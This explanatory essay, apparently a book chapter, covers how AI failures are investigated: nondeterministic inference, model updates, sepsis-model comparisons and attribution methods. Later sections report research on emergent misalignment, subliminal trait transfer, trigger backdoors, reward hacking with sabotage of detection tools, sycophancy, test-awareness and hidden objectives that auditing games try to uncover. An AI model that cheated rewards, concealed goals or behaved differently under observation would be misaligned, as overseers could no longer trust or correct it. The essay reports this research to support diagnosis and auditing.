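For a language model, the setting includes the company that runs it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, many providers can offer it under the same name, but they may use different software, compress the weights to save memory, or interpret requests differently. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared samples of text from 31 commercial services with text from the original weights of Meta's Llama models. The outputs of 11 services differed from those of the original weights by more than chance would explain. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, and the altered outputs aren't necessarily worse.

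Investigators sometimes find out why the same model performs differently in different settings. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on mathematics competition questions at a range of providers. The model scored about 93% at several providers but 80% on Microsoft's Azure service. A Microsoft engineer attributed most of the shortfall to an outdated version of the serving software, which ran the model at medium reasoning effort even when "high" was requested. Anthropic also traced a period of poor answers in 2025 to faults in how it served its models. Testing a good copy of the weights would not have revealed faults like these.

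The prompt is also part of the setting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and saw accuracy differ by as much as 76 percentage points for one version of Llama 2. This was an extreme case, and the model is now old. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the apparent sensitivity in newer models came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong if they were phrased unexpectedly. The variation shrank considerably when another language model judged the answers by meaning. A change in measured performance can therefore come from how it is measured, as it did with the definitions of sepsis.

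### Why identical requests get different answers

Even when one provider runs one model, the same request may get different answers, because the software normally draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities that the model calculates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same text. In practice, it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why.

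Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Running a language model involves a huge number of such sums, which chips divide among many processors. Thinking Machines showed that variation in the totals during ordinary text generation does not come from processors finishing in an unpredictable order, although engineers often assumed it did. When the company repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last digit.

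The order of addition depends on other users' requests, because a server saves time by processing several requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each processor has enough work to compute whole sums alone. A small batch would leave some processors idle, so the software splits each sum among several of them and combines the parts at the end. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added and the points at which they are rounded. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, which no individual user can see or control.

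The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is more probable. The model then continues from different text, and the two answers may diverge further with each token.

Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and received 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After the company rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test with a smaller model.

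A second team confirmed that the remedy works in other software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) compared normal and deterministic modes using three methods for one part of the calculation. In 50 trials of each test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one per test.

### What this does to reproducing a failure

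An investigator with a complete record of a request and its settings therefore can't be sure of reproducing the answer, which may also have depended on how many other people were using the service at that moment. If the provider did not record this, the investigator can only repeat the request many times and hope that the failure returns. For an outcome as rare as "New York City" in the Feynman test, at 8 in 1,000, the investigator would need about 375 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming that the mix of batch sizes is similar to the original one.

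Trying the request on a quiet test server can be misleading. If it is the only request, the batch size never changes, so at a temperature of zero the server will give the same answer every time. A thousand correct answers in a row are then no better evidence than one. (Some models also behave differently when they suspect a test, which is a separate reason to distrust a rerun.)

Deterministic software makes later failures easier to replay, though only on the same hardware and software versions. It also makes experiments easier to interpret, because if an investigator changes one word of a prompt and the answer changes, the new wording caused the difference. But it can't recover the conditions of an incident that happened without it. Rounding explains only why a failure happens some of the time. If a system approves a dangerous request on busy afternoons and refuses it at night, the investigator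 still has to find out why approval and refusal were almost equally probable.

### When several differences change together

Comparisons between settings show that context matters and can measure its total effect, but they are much worse at showing which part of the context was responsible. The results for the second version of Epic's sepsis model are an example. The figures below are from Wong and colleagues.

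| Health system | AUROC | Encounters with sepsis | Sepsis that began in the emergency department | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 5.9% | 39% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 7.1% | 44% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.7% | 72% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 2.2% | 60% | 20% |

Wong and colleagues suggest three explanations for the differences between sites: the model is better at detecting sepsis that began before patients reached the hospital, it does worse at specialist centres with more complicated patients, and missing blood counts may have affected the sites differently. The first two fit the table about equally well, because the two specialist centres, Michigan and Oregon, also had a smaller share of sepsis that began in the emergency department. The third fits less well, since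 MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and the second-highest share of missing counts. With only four sites, no statistical method can separate the explanations reliably. The model also differed between sites, because each health system had adjusted it to its own past patients before using it.

The mix of patients is another possible explanation. In the Massachusetts study, 68% of encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. Very few of them had sepsis, and a model can easily rank most of them below a seriously ill patient. Under the definition the model was trained on, its AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital with many minor cases may therefore report a higher AUROC even if the model is no better at judging difficult cases. MetroHealth may be such a hospital, since its median encounter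 lasted about five hours, compared with 30 hours in Oregon.

Comparing departments within one organisation removes some differences between settings, such as the record system. Dutta and colleagues still found that the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours fell from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They argue that intensive-care patients are harder to rank because nearly all are at high risk. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* suggests another possible reason. At a single hospital, 95% of the clinical measurements studied were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% were in intensive care. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages may exaggerate the contrast.

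Studying more sites would help. Epic said that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, but those copies may differ because hospitals can adjust the model locally. The first version is weaker but better suited to comparing hospitals, because its coefficients are the same everywhere and more than 100 organisations still used it. If enough of them measured sepsis in the same way and pooled their results, researchers could compare hospitals that have different patients but similar laboratory routines, or vice versa.

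## Experiments on retraining, fine-tuning and data updates

In the field studies, the model stayed the same while its setting changed. The reverse happens when a developer updates a model that people already use. The developer may retrain the model fully on newer data or fine-tune it, which means training the existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Some operators retrain on a schedule, while others retrain when a drift detector, a program that compares incoming data with the training data, detects a difference. According to *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025), such detectors can be too sensitive and trigger unnecessary retraining. Researchers can measure what an update changed by testing the old and new versions on the same cases.

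### Better on average, worse on some cases

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and its successor gets 920. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the opposite. The successor might have 30 negative flips and 50 positive ones. Someone who relies on one of those 30 cases will see a new failure in a model that is better on average. The accuracy scores show only that there are 20 more positive flips than negative ones. They would be the same with no negative flips and 20 positive ones, or with 80 and 100.

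Ordinary training does nothing to preserve any particular correct answer. The work on underspecification suggests that models with similar scores may still get different cases wrong.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured how often a new image-recognition model gets wrong what the old one got right. They compared two copies of the ResNet-152 network that differed only in the random values training started from. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements are images that only the first copy got right, replacing it with the second would break about 5.2% of cases without improving overall accuracy. Upgrading from AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, to ResNet-152 greatly reduced the error rate but still broke about 3% of cases.

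Developers can reduce negative flips if they accept a slightly higher error rate or a much larger model. Yan and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the examples that the old one got right. In a test with a smaller network, this cut negative flips from 6.4% of images to 2.4%, while the error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of many networks did better on both measures but required about 16 times as many parameters. Adding data does not solve the problem by itself. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes how retraining a classifier on old and new data together improves its performance but produces many negative flips.

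### Did GPT-4 get worse?

In 2023 many users complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions on several tasks. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

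The prompt told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's March version wrote about 638 characters per answer, while the June version wrote about 4, little more than "yes" or "no". Without the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the decline came from the June version leaving out its reasoning.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in its first round of training, and later fine-tuning affects whether they appear in response to a given prompt. They also noticed that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so they concluded that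 both were guessing.

Chen and colleagues later added their own composite numbers to the test, and the figures above come from that revised test. The two sets of results can be reconciled because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of the composites in the range. The March version could apparently find small factors when it wrote out its steps, but probably did not check for large ones.

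"GPT-4 got worse" could therefore mean that the update had removed an ability, or that the old prompts no longer brought it out. A new prompt may be enough to fix the second problem, but a wrong answer looks the same in both cases. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. The programmer Simon Willison doubted the claims of decline but objected that OpenAI was changing its models without release notes (Willison, 2023). Without those notes, outsiders had to infer what had changed from the models' answers.

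### Recent measurements on language models

Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, a single failure after an update is weak evidence of a negative flip. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each version 2,000 exam questions ten times. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. By Cacioli's test for changes too large to be chance, accuracy rose on 11.0% of the questions and fell on 10.3%. Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3 in physics but better in law, economics and psychology. In a second pair, Qwen 3 did worse than the earlier version in law but better in the other three subjects.

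The exact shares are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives counts for Llama that imply 16% and 14%. The test is also lenient, because its formula counts a question as changed if the number of correct answers in ten runs shifts by two. If an unchanged model had a 50% chance of getting a question right, its results would shift by at least that much in about half of all comparisons between two sets of ten runs. However, 71% of the Llama questions that Cacioli counts as changed shifted by four answers or more, which is much harder to attribute to chance. For Qwen, the number of deteriorations was within the range that Cacioli obtained by shuffling the version labels.

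Cacioli also checked what a single run per question would have shown for Llama. It would have missed 42% of the changes that the repeated runs identified, and a quarter of the changes it flagged would have been ones the repeated runs had not identified.

Whether an update helps can depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models judge how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. One prompt asked for a grade directly. The other had the model rate the passage against a fixed list of questions, and software calculated a grade from those ratings. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, agreement with the human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under the first prompt and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under the second. Deployers using different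 prompts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same update. This interaction is like the one in the table of failure rates, but measured on real models.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict which cases an update would break. They studied six updates of small open-weight models on multiple-choice, mathematics and programming tests, using signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the two versions' probabilities. No signal worked best everywhere. On one multiple-choice test, low confidence identified negative flips fairly well among questions that the old model had answered correctly, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. But operators usually don't know which answers were correct, and without that information the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

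### Insecure code and harmful advice

These measurements cover the tasks that an update was meant to improve. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on subjects that the training examples never mention. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

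The team then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, which here means that they contained harmful aims or advice. They included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion of a hitman for a user who was fed up with a husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The team calls this effect emergent misalignment and first reported it in February 2025.

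Three comparisons narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour either. When the team kept the insecure code but had the users in the examples ask for it, for example for teaching, the effect did not appear. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply, because an assistant that secretly gives its user dangerous code is acting maliciously, unlike one that supplies it on request.

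An investigator with only the training data would have predicted that the model would write insecure programs, and would have recommended a security review of its code. Even a perfect audit of that code could not have distinguished the harmful dataset from the harmless one, because the datasets differed in their requests. An investigator with only the model's answers would probably have searched the training data for violent or extremist text and found none.

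The behaviour can also be difficult to reproduce. The team trained some models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem. Models trained on insecure code without a trigger gave misaligned answers more often when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. The team had GPT-4o generate number sequences under instructions to be "evil and misaligned", removed the instructions from the data, and fine-tuned models on the sequences. The data contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. These models gave misaligned answers, mostly when questions had the same format as the training data. Sequences generated without the instructions had almost no effect.

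These experiments show that narrow training can cause broad changes, but not how often it does so in practice. The data were artificial, another language model graded the answers, and the rate of misaligned answers ranged from almost zero in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict real harm. They also cite work that found features inside a model associated with a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened these features, which may explain why the harmful behaviours appear together, but they consider the cause an open question.

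### Traits hidden in ordinary data

The 666s in the number sequences would have given an investigator a clue. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) removed such clues and found that a trait could still pass from one model to another.

Researchers instructed a small version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction did not produce this increase. In another experiment, the numbers came from a model with emergent misalignment, and they removed numbers with bad associations. The model trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to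 nearly 10% of questions, while control models did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built from different base models, which suggests that it depends on their shared starting weights rather than on a code in the numbers that any reader could learn to recognise. Suppose the first model, the teacher, has moved from the starting weights by a small amount Δ, and the student is still at the starting point. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the outputs on the number data. If training minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs, its first small step moves the student in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is |*J*Δ|², which cannot be negative. So imitating the teacher on any data moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from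 them. The argument covers only small steps, but the experiments suggest that the effect survives longer training.

An investigator who read every line of the data would conclude that it was harmless. The student's answers would reveal the trait, but not that it came from a file of numbers. The most useful evidence would be a record of which model generated the data and what instructions and training that model had received. Developers have good reason to keep such records because they often train models on the outputs of other models.

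### Learning to cheat at programming

A model can learn bad behaviour even if nobody chooses bad examples for it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to complete tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earns a high score more likely. Reward hacking means getting the score without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests can make the testing software exit early and report success.

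In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), researchers at Anthropic studied what happens when a model learns reward hacking, or cheating on its training tasks. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because those methods worked on them. The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training it began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

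The team then gave the model standard safety training based on ordinary conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. An investigator who tested it only by chatting would have concluded that the problem was solved. One who saw only the task descriptions would have found normal programming exercises and no examples of sabotage.

Again, the context of training mattered as much as the behaviour. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the model in the system prompt that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. An investigator would therefore need the training prompts as well as a record of what the scoring software rewarded. The experiment doesn't show that the models Anthropic sells behave this way, since the researchers supplied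 the tricks and picked tasks where those tricks worked.

### Models that change their own training data

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the training data, but a system in use can also alter the data used to train its next version. Suppose 1,000 hospital patients have a warning sign, and 200 of them would die without extra treatment. A model learns to predict this risk and alerts staff, who save half of the 200. The hospital's records now show 100 deaths among 1,000 such patients. A model retrained on those records will estimate a risk of 10% instead of 20%, and may stop raising the alerts that kept the patients alive.

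Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this loop with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians acted on a model's predictions of death and how well the treatment worked, then retrained the model on the altered outcomes. With the alert threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity (the share of survivors for whom the model correctly raises no alert) fell by 9% to 39% after a single retraining. A mortality model also performed worse if the hospital had already introduced a model for kidney injury.

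The results of this simulation depend on assumptions about clinicians, but they show why checking the data for errors may not be enough: every death and survival in the records would be correct. To find the cause, investigators would need to know which patients had triggered alerts and what the staff did next. Simply comparing patients with and without alerts would not establish the cause, because the patients who triggered alerts were sicker to begin with.

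### Precautions and their limits

The simplest protection against unexpected changes is pinning, in which a deployer requests a fixed version of a model and moves to a new one only after testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that in 2023 OpenAI kept such versions available for only a few months. Pinning keeps the model's weights the same, along with its faults, but the software that serves the model can still change.

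Another option is to keep the old model in reserve. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that choose between the old and new answers case by case. Sheng and Lu tested a simple version, which sent the 10% of cases with the highest predicted risk back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss produced a clear net gain, which was 1.8 percentage points on a test of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. The old model is weaker on average, so returning cases to it also gives up some of the new model's improvements.

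A regression suite is a set of older tests, like those for the billing program, that developers rerun on every new version. It detects negative flips only in cases that someone thought to include. A suite for a coding assistant, for example, would probably not include questions about marriage.

Test suites built from past incidents can be too narrow in another way. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, discuss a driverless system that was involved in a fatal crash with a parked fire engine in 2023 and a dangerous incident with a parked school bus in 2025. They infer from the absence of further reports that the developer had fixed the problem with fire engines. They recommend testing for the whole condition, in this case a public service vehicle stopped in traffic with pedestrians nearby. This would also reduce the number of updates, each of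 which could cause regressions. In their mathematical model, correcting 1,000 failing situations one at a time, with an 80% chance of success each time, takes about 9,400 rounds. If the situations fall into 50 equal groups and developers can correct a whole group at once with a 40% chance of success, it takes about 560 rounds. The model assumes that developers can identify the groups and that no correction breaks anything else, so it probably overstates the benefit of their proposal.

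In a staged release, the developer gives an update to a small share of users before everyone else. If the developer chooses those users at random, the version is the only systematic difference between the two groups, and investigators can attribute a difference in failure rates to the update. Rare failures are still hard to detect. Suppose an update raises the rate of a serious failure from 1 to 2 in 100,000 requests. A trial of 100,000 requests would have about a 14% chance of showing no failures, while the old version would have about a 26% chance of producing two or more in the same number of requests. The developer also has to measure the relevant behaviour. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic, although small trials with users had looked favourable before its release.

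In the US, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make specified future changes without applying again. Under the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update.

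Such a plan is useful to an investigator because it records what was supposed to change and how the manufacturer meant to check it. It works best for a device with a narrow purpose and changes that the manufacturer can foresee. Writing one for a general-purpose language model is much harder, because users may depend on behaviour that the developer has never tested. A plan can also miss new failures if it requires only that overall accuracy not fall. The update from 90% to 92% would meet that requirement despite its 30 new failures.

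## Tests of diagnostic tools on failures with a known cause

After a real incident, investigators have no known cause to check a diagnosis against, so a tool's convincing but false explanations may go unnoticed. Researchers test diagnostic tools with planted faults, which are defects they put into a system on purpose, and see whether the tool, or a person using it, can find them.

### How feature attribution works

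The researchers who studied COVID-19 X-rays used feature attribution to score the parts of an image, but it also works on other kinds of input. Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk that someone won't repay a loan. For a typical applicant the estimate is 10%. For one applicant, who has a low income and has recently applied for many other loans, it is 40%. To find out why, the bank runs the model again with one or both inputs set to typical values:

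| | Few recent applications | Many recent applications |
|---|---|---|
| Typical income | 10% | 12% |
| Low income | 20% | 40% |

SHAP, a widely used method, applies Shapley's rule to these numbers. The low income adds 10 points if it comes first and 28 if it comes second, so it scores 19, and the applications score 11. Together the scores make up the 30-point difference between this applicant and the typical one. (In practice, SHAP usually compares the applicant with many examples from the training data.)

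Integrated gradients, another common method, moves all the inputs together in small steps from a baseline, such as the typical applicant, to their actual values. It adds up how much each input changes the output along the way. For a model *f*, an input *x* and a baseline *b*, the score of feature *j* is

(*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ (*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. These scores also add up to the difference between the two outputs. In an image, every pixel is a feature, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map.

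### Planted faults in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and examined the heat maps from 15 attribution methods. The first fault was a shortcut in the training photographs, where every bird had sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest. The model classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. The heat maps highlighted the background.

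The methods did worse on the other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the heat map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as the map from a model trained on the correct label. When they replaced trained weights with random ones, starting from the layers nearest the output, the maps from several methods barely changed, so those methods can't reveal a fault in those layers. Some maps also looked normal when the model received a kind of image that wasn't in its training data.

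The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the attribution method, and 2 or 3 for a model that relied on the background. Most testers noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected the models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted dog breeds were wrong. Testers don't have that clue when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

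The first study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't know about. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They knew which shortcut to look for because they had added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

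The table shows how closely the heat maps for images with a tag matched an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
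| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A useful method would score high when the model relies on the tag and low when it doesn't. On the dog photographs, the two scores were nearly the same, and the gradient method marked the tag slightly more in the model that ignored it. A heat map that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model used it.

Shortcuts are even harder to detect when the user doesn't know about them. Someone who has never thought about hospital tags may look only at images without one, where a heat map has no tag to highlight. The methods struggled with the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", but the user has to think of the concept and supply examples. Training point ranking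 lists the training images that most influenced a prediction, but it helps only if the user picks a test image that contains the clue.

In a second user study, the researchers warned only some of the 200 participants about possible shortcuts. Participants who saw no explanation gave a model that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 4 out of 5. Unwarned participants gave it a median of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among warned participants, only those who used concept activation rejected it, with a median of 2.

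Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that evaluations like this one have serious weaknesses, and that explanations can contain information about a shortcut which new techniques could extract. That evaluation's results give this objection some support. On hand X-rays without a tag, three of the four methods produced heat maps for the sound and faulty models that were only weakly similar by the study's own rule of thumb, so software might detect a difference that people overlook. But after an incident, investigators rarely have a sound copy of the model to compare with.

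### An impossibility theorem and its limits

The bank can't tell from the 19 points for income whether a slightly higher income would lower the applicant's risk. With a single typical applicant as the baseline, SHAP uses only the four outputs in the table. In one model with those outputs, the risk might fall steadily as income rises from low to typical. In another, it might rise at first and then fall. A small pay rise would lower the applicant's risk under the first model and raise it under the second, but SHAP gives income 19 points in both.

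Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

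Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls when one input increases slightly, and has some rule for deciding this from the attribution scores. Let *s*₁ be the rule's lowest probability of being right across all the models whose output rises, and *s*₂ its lowest probability across all those whose output falls. The theorem says that

*s*₁ + *s*₂ ≤ 1

for any rule. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the actual input but get the same score, by adjusting what they do further away. The same argument applies to any other pair of hypotheses about small changes, such as whether an input has some effect or none. A score of zero is therefore not proof that an input has no effect, although Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew this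 conclusion about patient eligibility rules.

The theorem holds when the baseline includes values outside the range of small changes that the user is asking about, and the kind of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks are normally flexible enough. Attribution works correctly for linear models, which are not.

The theorem is about the worst case, so the networks that training produces may not be this difficult. Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but on images every method performed close to random guessing. However, the image tests were about single pixels, and an investigator would more often ask about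 a whole tag or marker.

They recommend instead changing the input and running the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of ten watermark pixels on the output, assuming that the output never changes faster than the input. By the same formula, five runs are enough for one pixel. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works best when investigators already suspect something specific.

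*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a related criticism, showing that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions if the features work together as a group. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. For the loan applicant, the combination of a low income and many applications, which accounts for 18 of the 30 points, would get its own score. Attribution scores can still help after an incident by suggesting which part of an input to change first.

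### Auditing games

With language models, the planted fault is usually a tendency rather than a reliance on part of an image. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known game, which researchers at Anthropic ran in 2025. They first trained a model on documents about supposed errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Then they trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

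Three of the four teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, used prompts designed to draw out the behaviour, and examined the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it did not find the objective. Access to the data helped a lot because the documents described the errors in plain words. The same access would have helped much less in the subliminal-learning experiments, where the training data were lists of harmless-looking numbers.

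Anthropic later gave the same task to an automated investigator, a language model with auditing tools. A single run found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many runs raised this to 42%.

One model with one flaw is not enough to compare tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour into some models with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with as many ordinary ones, and into others with 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained every model not to reveal its behaviour when asked, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

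The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, which had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. At the end of an attempt it made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them was right. These are some of the overall success rates:

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
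| Chat, and a second model that writes varied openings for raw text to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a second model that varies prompts for writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a second model that writes varied openings for the answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a tool that shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

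The three best tools were useful because their prompts were varied. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Petri did worse overall but revealed different behaviors. With Petri's summaries, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 with ordinary chat. It identified a planted concern with animal welfare in 37 attempts with Petri's summaries and 60 with ordinary chat.

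Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the investigator. The investigator used some tools too little, failed to separate useful results from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a correct hypothesis. Many of the quality testers in the heat-map study had a similar problem. They noticed that the model was relying on the background but did not reject the model.

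The success rates can make the investigator seem more useful than it is, because an investigator allowed ten guesses may be right 58% of the time but still leave people with ten hypotheses to check. However, a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do considerably better.

*AuditBench* also tests a different task from diagnosing an incident. Its investigator has to discover what a model does wrong, whereas after an incident people usually know that and want to know why. The first auditing game was closer to diagnosis, because the teams had to find the objective behind a set of odd behaviours.

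### Tools that read a model's internal activity

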